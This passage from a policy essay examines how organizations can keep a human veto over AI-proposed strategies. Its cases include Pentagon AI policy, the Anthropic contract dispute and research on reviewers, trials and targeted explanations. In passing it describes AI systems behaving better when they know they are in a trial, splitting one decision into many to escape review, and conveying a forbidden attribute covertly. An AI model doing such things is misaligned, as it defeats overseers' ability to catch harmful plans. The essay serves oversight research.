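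Observers disagree about whether the memorandum makes AI governance more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a move from cautious governance to rapid adoption, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets it and an executive order from the same week as signs of greater caution. A summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to government agencies, partly supports Klare's interpretation, since it lists requirements that AI be reliable, steerable and controllable and that commanders remain responsible. However, a commander can steer a system, switch it off and take responsibility for it without being able to judge its plans.

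The January strategy contains no requirement for human judgement. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the strategy does not mention the directive. Under the strategy, future funding for AI systems will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. One of the strategy's projects is a network of AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. If commanders often refused the agents' proposals, the usage figures could fall, which would give officials who wanted the project to continue a reason to discourage refusals.

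The targeting doctrine is more cautious in places. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for what their forces do. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

A memo on defences against drones, signed on 28 September, shows how an institution can pressure officials who reject requests. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

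The memo covers permission to deploy equipment and leaves the rules for using it unchanged. A similar rule for campaign plans would most hinder vetoes of plans that commanders cannot understand. A commander who refuses a plan because it would leave a city without water can record that reason, but one who cannot tell whether a plan would work can record only her own uncertainty, which may look weak beside a forecast of victory.

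The department is also reorganizing around autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo set deadlines for the new command two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known American dispute over military AI in 2026 was about who may insist on human judgement. While negotiating a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using its models in autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. It argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Its position was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows some weapons to choose their own targets.

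The Pentagon would not accept limits set by a contractor. Its January strategy had already required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. According to Defense One (2026), any use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general.

In February the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the designation "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a case about a separate designation under a different rule. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work,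 according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Both sides appealed to predictability. Anthropic was concerned that an AI system might behave unreliably with a weapon. The government argued that the company's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable systems during an operation. The appeals court considered it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon had authorized. When a supplier builds in a restriction, it creates a veto that no officer controls, so even a commander who believes in strict human approval might object to it.

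The case also shows that insisting on human oversight can be expensive for a supplier. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic lost the work through a customer's decision, not because a rival had a better product, so this isn't quite the competitive pressure described in the race models. But other suppliers will have noticed, and NSPM-11 gives them another reason to be careful. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), it directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy.

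### The talks at the United Nations

No treaty yet settles how much human judgement autonomous weapons need. In November 2026 the member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to spend two more years on the question, but their agreement does not yet require any human judgement. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

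Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of weakening the text. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, so opposition from countries developing the weapons was a bigger obstacle than a lack of support.

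The Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest to a rule against strategies that overseers cannot understand, but it would cover the weapon and not the campaign plan behind it. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a rule requiring human approval, because a drone's owner can change its software overnight so that it attacks without waiting for an officer's order.

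## Ways to keep a veto and lower its cost

An organization can keep its veto and lose less by using it, even where nobody can enforce a rule requiring human approval. In the starting example, overseers give up 198 good plans to stop 8 drifted ones, which is worthwhile only if a drifted plan would lose more than about 26 times what a good one gains. Overseers can lower that figure by recognizing more of the good plans, losing less when they hesitate, or using the veto only where a mistake would be worst. If the veto still puts the organization at a disadvantage, common rules can impose the same disadvantage on its rivals.

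### Teaching overseers to recognize good plans

A veto hurts competitiveness mostly by blocking good plans that reviewers cannot recognize as good, so an obvious remedy is to teach reviewers to recognize more of them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with some of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays at a superhuman level.

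AlphaZero searches many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns in its internal calculations, which they called concepts, that were stronger throughout the preferred line. Many concepts were familiar to people or useful in only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked a concept could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns found in human games described those concepts too well for them to count as new. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived.

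Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, solved puzzles that depended on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 25% | 47% |

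In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The detour looks like a waste of time at first, but a strong player who sees the whole line can follow it, so a plan that seems hard to understand may only need a better explanation.

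The players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The study had no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so the gains may have come from an easier second set of puzzles or from players learning to look for odder moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The study also covered only concepts that another program had already learned, so it provides little evidence about AlphaZero's concepts that are harder to teach.

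Suppose the supermarket's managers recognized good flagged plans at the same rate as the grandmasters solved puzzles, and still stopped all 8 drifted plans. The break-even loss would fall from about 20 before the lessons to about 14 after them. The lessons would also take managers' time, which the grandmasters' results don't include.

The larger difficulty is that AlphaZero was trained to win at chess, which is also the grandmaster's goal, whereas the supermarket's systems may have drifted from what its managers want. If they have, managers who study the systems' solutions may learn to share their mistakes, and would then approve more drifted plans as well as more good ones. Managers could reduce this risk by studying only plans whose results are already known, but there would be few of these, and some of the results would be incomplete.

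The grandmasters also learned from examples without descriptions of the concepts, which the researchers themselves struggled to put into words. A manager who learned this way might be right about a plan but unable to convince her board. Schut and colleagues suggest letting learners try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why those moves fail. Managers could similarly ask how the profit forecast changes if the chain keeps its two old suppliers. If it hardly changes, they can keep the suppliers and approve the rest of the plan.

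### Using AI systems as reviewers

Managers who cannot judge a plan can ask a second AI system for help. In *debate*, one system argues for the plan, another argues against it, and a person decides which made the better case. This could work because a flaw is often easier to check than to find. The opposing system might notice that six of the eleven new suppliers buy their vegetables from the same farm, which the managers could confirm with a few phone calls.

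Debate helps less with a good plan, because the defender would need a short argument that the managers could check, and the pricing plan may not have one. Debate is therefore more likely to raise the detection rate, *t*, than to lower the false-positive rate, *f*.

An AI reviewer that makes the decision itself could lower *f* directly, because it would not need to convince anyone. But Catalini and colleagues warn that it could share the blind spots of the system it reviews. Although their argument is theoretical, the veto example shows how much could depend on whether it is correct.

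Suppose an AI reviewer examines the 206 flagged plans and approves nine in ten of the good ones. An independent reviewer also approves one in ten of the drifted plans, while one with shared blind spots approves half of them. If each drifted plan would lose 100 units, the results are as follows.

| Who decides on flagged plans | Drifted plans stopped | Good plans refused | Net value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
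| Nobody, all are refused | 8 | 198 | 592 |
| Independent AI reviewer | 7.2 | 20 | 690 |
| AI reviewer with shared blind spots | 4 | 20 | 370 |

Using the independent reviewer is better than refusing everything, but using the other is worse. Managers would struggle to tell which one they had, because the independent reviewer refuses about 27 plans and the other about 24. They could find out by planting harmful plans among the real ones, but only if the people who write the planted plans don't share the reviewer's blind spots.

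Extra reviewers help only to the extent that they make different errors. If two reviewers each miss one drifted plan in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same plan one time in a hundred. Two copies of the same model might miss the same one in ten. A firm can buy its reviewer from a different developer, but models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. The translation of Bun also had tests that did not depend on any model's judgment, but no comparable tests exist for a business strategy.

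### Trying a plan before refusing it

The supermarket's managers could have tried the pricing plan in three towns. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) analyses when a regulator should require such a trial of a new AI product, and much of its reasoning also applies inside a firm.

In their model, a developer can release a product to a limited number of people, see what happens, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. The harm to each household grows in proportion to the number of users, so a trial with 1 percent of users does about 1 percent of the harm. The chance of learning anything useful is

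(users in the trial / users needed to be certain of learning)^α

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. When it is close to 0, even a tiny trial is almost sure to be informative.

Suppose the chain operates in 300 towns, and its managers can be sure of learning the plan's effects only by adopting it in all of them. A trial in three towns has a 63 percent chance of being informative if α is 0.1, but only a 10 percent chance if α is 0.5 and a 1 percent chance if α is 1. Nobody knows α for a strategy that has never been tried, so if a trial reveals no problems, the managers may not know whether the plan is safe or the trial was too small.

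In the formula, a trial reduces what the firm loses on good plans. If a trial costs about as much as the two-week delay in the earlier example, and any damage during trials is ignored, the break-even loss is again about 6 when trials expose all 8 drifted plans, 12 when they expose 4, and 50 when they expose only 1. The break-even loss is lower than for outright refusal only if trials expose at least 2 of the 8.

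Even then, refusal can be better when losses are large. If each drifted plan loses 100 units, trials that expose half of the drifted plans have a net value of about 350, compared with 592 for refusing every flagged plan. Trials therefore suit plans that could do moderate harm and would show it quickly.

Some harms appear late, such as the vulnerability to rare shortages in Cotra's supply-chain example. If a serious shortage happens once in ten years, a three-month trial has about a 2.5 percent chance of including one. Guerreiro and colleagues partly account for this by letting the short-run harm differ from the long-run harm by a random amount, so some doubt remains even after an informative trial. But in their model the short-run harm is as likely to overstate the long-run harm as to understate it. In the supply-chain case, a short trial would nearly always make the plan look better than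 it is.

Other harm appears only at scale. A supplier that loses the chain's orders in three towns can find other customers, but it may go bankrupt if it loses them in 300. Rival chains may ignore a local price cut but respond to a national one. A trial can also make a good plan look bad, for instance if the eleven small suppliers would offer low prices only in return for national orders. If the systems know which towns are in the trial, they may behave better there than elsewhere.

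The model also assumes that withdrawing the product ends the harm. Trials work less well when it doesn't. For example, a commander cannot take back a strike after seeing its results.

Regulators already use this approach in other industries. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms could test new financial products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. American and German authorities have run pilot programmes for self-driving cars in defined areas. It soon becomes clear in a pilot if a car brakes too late, so these programmes are better evidence for trials of products with visible faults than for trials of strategies whose faults take longer to appear.

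### Keeping the veto for high stakes

A firm can often tell that some decisions could do far more damage than others, though the starting example treats every drifted plan as equally harmful. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals are high-stakes and include 8 of the 10 drifted plans. If the overseers veto flagged plans only in that group, at the same detection and false-positive rates, they stop 6.4 drifted plans and refuse 18.4 good ones.

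| Proposals subject to the veto | Drifted plans stopped | Good plans refused | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 8 | 198 | 26 |
| 100 high-stakes, correctly sorted | 6.4 | 18.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 supposedly high-stakes, with only 4 of the drifted plans | 3.2 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.8 | 19.8 | 26 |

The selective veto keeps 80 percent of the protection with about 9 percent as many mistaken refusals. About a quarter of the plans it flags have drifted, compared with 4 percent before, so reviewers have more reason to take each flag seriously. Extending the veto to the other 900 proposals would stop 1.6 more drifted plans and refuse about 180 more good ones. That would make sense only if a drifted plan in the low-stakes group caused a loss of more than about 118 units, in which case it would belong in the high-stakes group.

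Overseers could even refuse all 100 high-stakes proposals. They would stop all 8 dangerous plans, as many as the general veto stops, and give up 92 good plans instead of 198. The break-even loss would be 11.5, less than half that of the general veto. They also would not need to detect drift.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that good high-stakes plans gain no more than other good plans. If they gain 5 units each, the break-even loss of the selective veto rises from about 3 to about 15, and refusing all 100 proposals makes sense only if a drifted proposal loses more than 57.5. A firm will therefore save less by restricting its veto if its best opportunities are also its most dangerous decisions.

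The other assumption is that the firm can sort proposals by stakes. The last row of the table shows that a random selection has the same break-even loss as the general veto, so the whole improvement comes from sorting. The third row, where half of the dangerous plans are wrongly sorted into the low-stakes group, is more worrying in practice. The break-even loss still looks low, and the overseers refuse about as many plans as they would with perfect sorting, but nearly 7 of the 10 drifted plans go ahead.

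Sorting strategies by stakes is probably easier than judging whether they will work. A manager who cannot tell whether the pricing plan will work can still see that it commits a large part of next year's revenue. Vercel already sorts code changes this way. But the possible damage is not always visible beforehand. A small change to how the supermarket forecasts demand may look harmless yet affect every order it places.

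A system can also split one large decision into many small ones, deliberately or not. If the managers review only plans to sell more than 100 products at a loss, 400 separate proposals, each to sell one product at a loss, would escape review. The managers could add up related changes over a quarter and apply the limit to the total, but someone would then have to decide which changes are related.

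Managers may find it easier to judge whether the firm can undo a decision than how much it could lose. The supermarket can raise its prices again next week, but the two suppliers it drops may sell their capacity to someone else. The managers could approve the price cuts and veto the change of suppliers, giving up whatever profit depended on doing both.

Economists have reached similar conclusions about AI in general. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Gans (2024), who argues that society may benefit from adopting AI faster, as long as it can reverse the decision, because using AI reveals its harms. They also cite Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) on the opposite case, in which people have a reason to wait because uncertainty about possible disasters resolves over time.

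Reserving the veto for irreversible actions is hardest in the military. A strike is both irreversible and urgent, so the veto would cause delay where an opponent can exploit it most easily. This rule would fit a three-month campaign plan better, since the staff have time to identify the few decisions they could not reverse.

### Asking about the feared harm

Overseers may not need to understand a whole plan. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares requiring a model simple enough to understand fully with requiring an explanation aimed at a particular concern. In the paper's theoretical model, a regulator oversees a lender that predicts which applicants will repay. The regulator wants somewhat different predictions than the lender does, such as ones that disadvantage minority applicants less. She cannot understand the lender's full model, but she can understand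 how its predictions vary with a few chosen facts about applicants.

A lender's overseer has two options. She can allow only models simple enough for her to understand completely, which gives her full control but makes the predictions less accurate. Or she can allow any model and set limits on a simple summary of the model. The lender then follows her limits on the facts in the summary but is free to use everything else as it likes.

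The second option is better for her when

*D* < *T*

*D* is the part of her disagreement with the lender that a simple summary fails to capture. *T* is the part of her own ideal rule that a simple model fails to capture. Suppose the best way to predict repayment uses hundreds of facts, but she and the lender disagree only about how to treat people with a gap in their employment. Then *D* is close to zero and *T* is large, so she should allow the complex model and ask about employment gaps.

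The choice of summary also matters. Suppose a company fears that a hiring model treats women unfairly by penalizing career gaps. A general summary describes whatever accounts for most of the variation in the model's scores, which might be whether applicants have a degree. It could be accurate and still leave out career gaps. A targeted summary describes how the scores vary with career gaps, even if those gaps affect only a few applicants.

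Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit records, each with 518 variables. Their explanations used five variables. The table shows how much more often the lender would approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants, and the average squared error of its predictions.

| What the regulator allows | Gap in approvals | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
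| Only a simple five-variable model | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| A complex model with a general explanation | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| A complex model with a targeted explanation | almost 0 | 0.1031 |

On this data, demanding full understanding was worse for both sides than requiring a targeted explanation. Requiring a simple model raised the error by 18 percent and left a gap, while the targeted explanation raised it by about 10 percent and nearly closed the gap. When the regulator chose the simple model herself, the gap was 1.0 points and the error was even larger.

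The targeted explanation did less well in a second test, where the regulator worried about a recession. The researchers assumed that a group of recently rejected applicants would all default in that recession. Compared with an unrestricted lender, the targeted explanation reduced prediction error in the recession by about 13 percent but raised it by about a third in good times. It also did hardly better than the general explanation. Even a well-targeted explanation can add a lot of error in good times if the regulator and the lender want very different things.

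The supermarket's managers might ask a targeted question, such as what happens to deliveries if any one of the eleven suppliers fails. If the answer were satisfactory, they could approve the plan without knowing why the prices should work. This lowers *f* in the formula, because they no longer refuse plans merely for being hard to explain as a whole. They also wouldn't have to trust the systems' own account, because they could run the forecast eleven times, leaving out a different supplier each time. The regulator's summary in the lending study likewise came from the model's predictions, not from the lender's description of them.

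Like a list of known dangers, the method depends on knowing what to look for. The regulator in the study knew what she and the lender disagreed about, but managers who fear drift often don't know what form it has taken, so they could get a reassuring answer about suppliers and miss a problem with customer data. A system may also shift the harm to something nobody is asking about, as the loan model in the MONA experiments did by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries.

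Blattner and colleagues find that requiring full simplicity is inefficient only when the two sides' disagreement is limited and complex models perform sufficiently better than simple ones. If overseers think a system's aims may differ from theirs in large and unpredictable ways, *D* could exceed *T*, in which case insisting on plans they can fully understand would be a better policy than asking targeted questions.

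### Making rivals bear the same cost

A firm that has reduced the cost of its veto may still grow more slowly than rivals without one. Liability can narrow this difference by making each firm bear more of *L* itself.

Guerreiro and colleagues show why this may not be enough. Developers are likely to be more optimistic about their products than the rest of society, so a penalty they don't expect to pay does little to deter them. Suppose a firm must pay the full 100 units for each drifted plan, but believes that only 0.2 percent of proposals have drifted when the true figure is 1 percent. It calculates that the veto is worthwhile only if a drifted plan loses more than about 131 units. The loss is only 100 units, so the firm drops the veto even though it is liable for the full amount.

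Charging firms in advance for the harm a regulator expects avoids some of this problem, because the charge no longer depends on the firm's own optimism. But in the same model, such charges can lead to too much experimentation in the short run. Mandatory insurance would work similarly, because the premium would reflect the insurer's estimate of the danger. Insurers usually base premiums on past claims, however, and there are few past claims for untried strategies.

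Penalties after the event can also make overseers too cautious. Blattner and colleagues point out that when results are uncertain, it is hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck. A manager who may be penalized for any plan that fails has a reason to refuse good but risky plans, which would raise *f*.

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer direct approval. The regulator either allows an AI product or requires a trial of a certain size, then uses the results to permit or forbid general release. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society because the decision no longer depends on the developer's private beliefs, though it does require the regulator's beliefs to be sound. A regulator could not approve thousands of business strategies a week, so this policy is more practical for the AI systems a firm uses than for the strategies those systems propose.

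Greater competition can also make it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from firms. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Callander and Li, who find that this happens when firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. She then becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations. A regulator of firms in a race may therefore make the same error as the supermarket's managers, but her decision affects a whole industry.

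Governments could instead pay for some of the checking. Catalini and colleagues want them to treat the tools and data for verifying AI systems' work as public goods, which would reduce every firm's review costs. This alone would change little in the starting example, where reviews account for only 10 of the 208 units that the veto costs. Even free reviews would lower the break-even loss only from 26 to about 25. To make a larger difference, public tools would have to help reviewers recognize good plans they now refuse.

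Audits could check whether competitors keep their vetoes. An auditor can read the record of refusals, confirm that overseers have the power to stop a plan, and count how many deliberately bad test plans the overseers catch. But when overseers cannot understand a strategy, the auditor has no better way to judge it, so an audit can show that a firm has a working veto but not that it refuses the right plans.

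The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes close to addressing the problem. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require designers of those systems to ensure that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, notice anomalies, and disregard or override its recommendations. The article does not require them to refuse output they cannot interpret, so a firm could comply and still let its overseers approve a plan that none of them understood.

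The Act's high-risk list includes hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. It does not include how a supermarket chooses suppliers or sets grocery prices, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Even in hiring, the duty mainly concerns whether people are able to intervene. If a firm gives its overseers every power the law requires but they lose their bonuses when they delay a plan, it may have no veto in practice.
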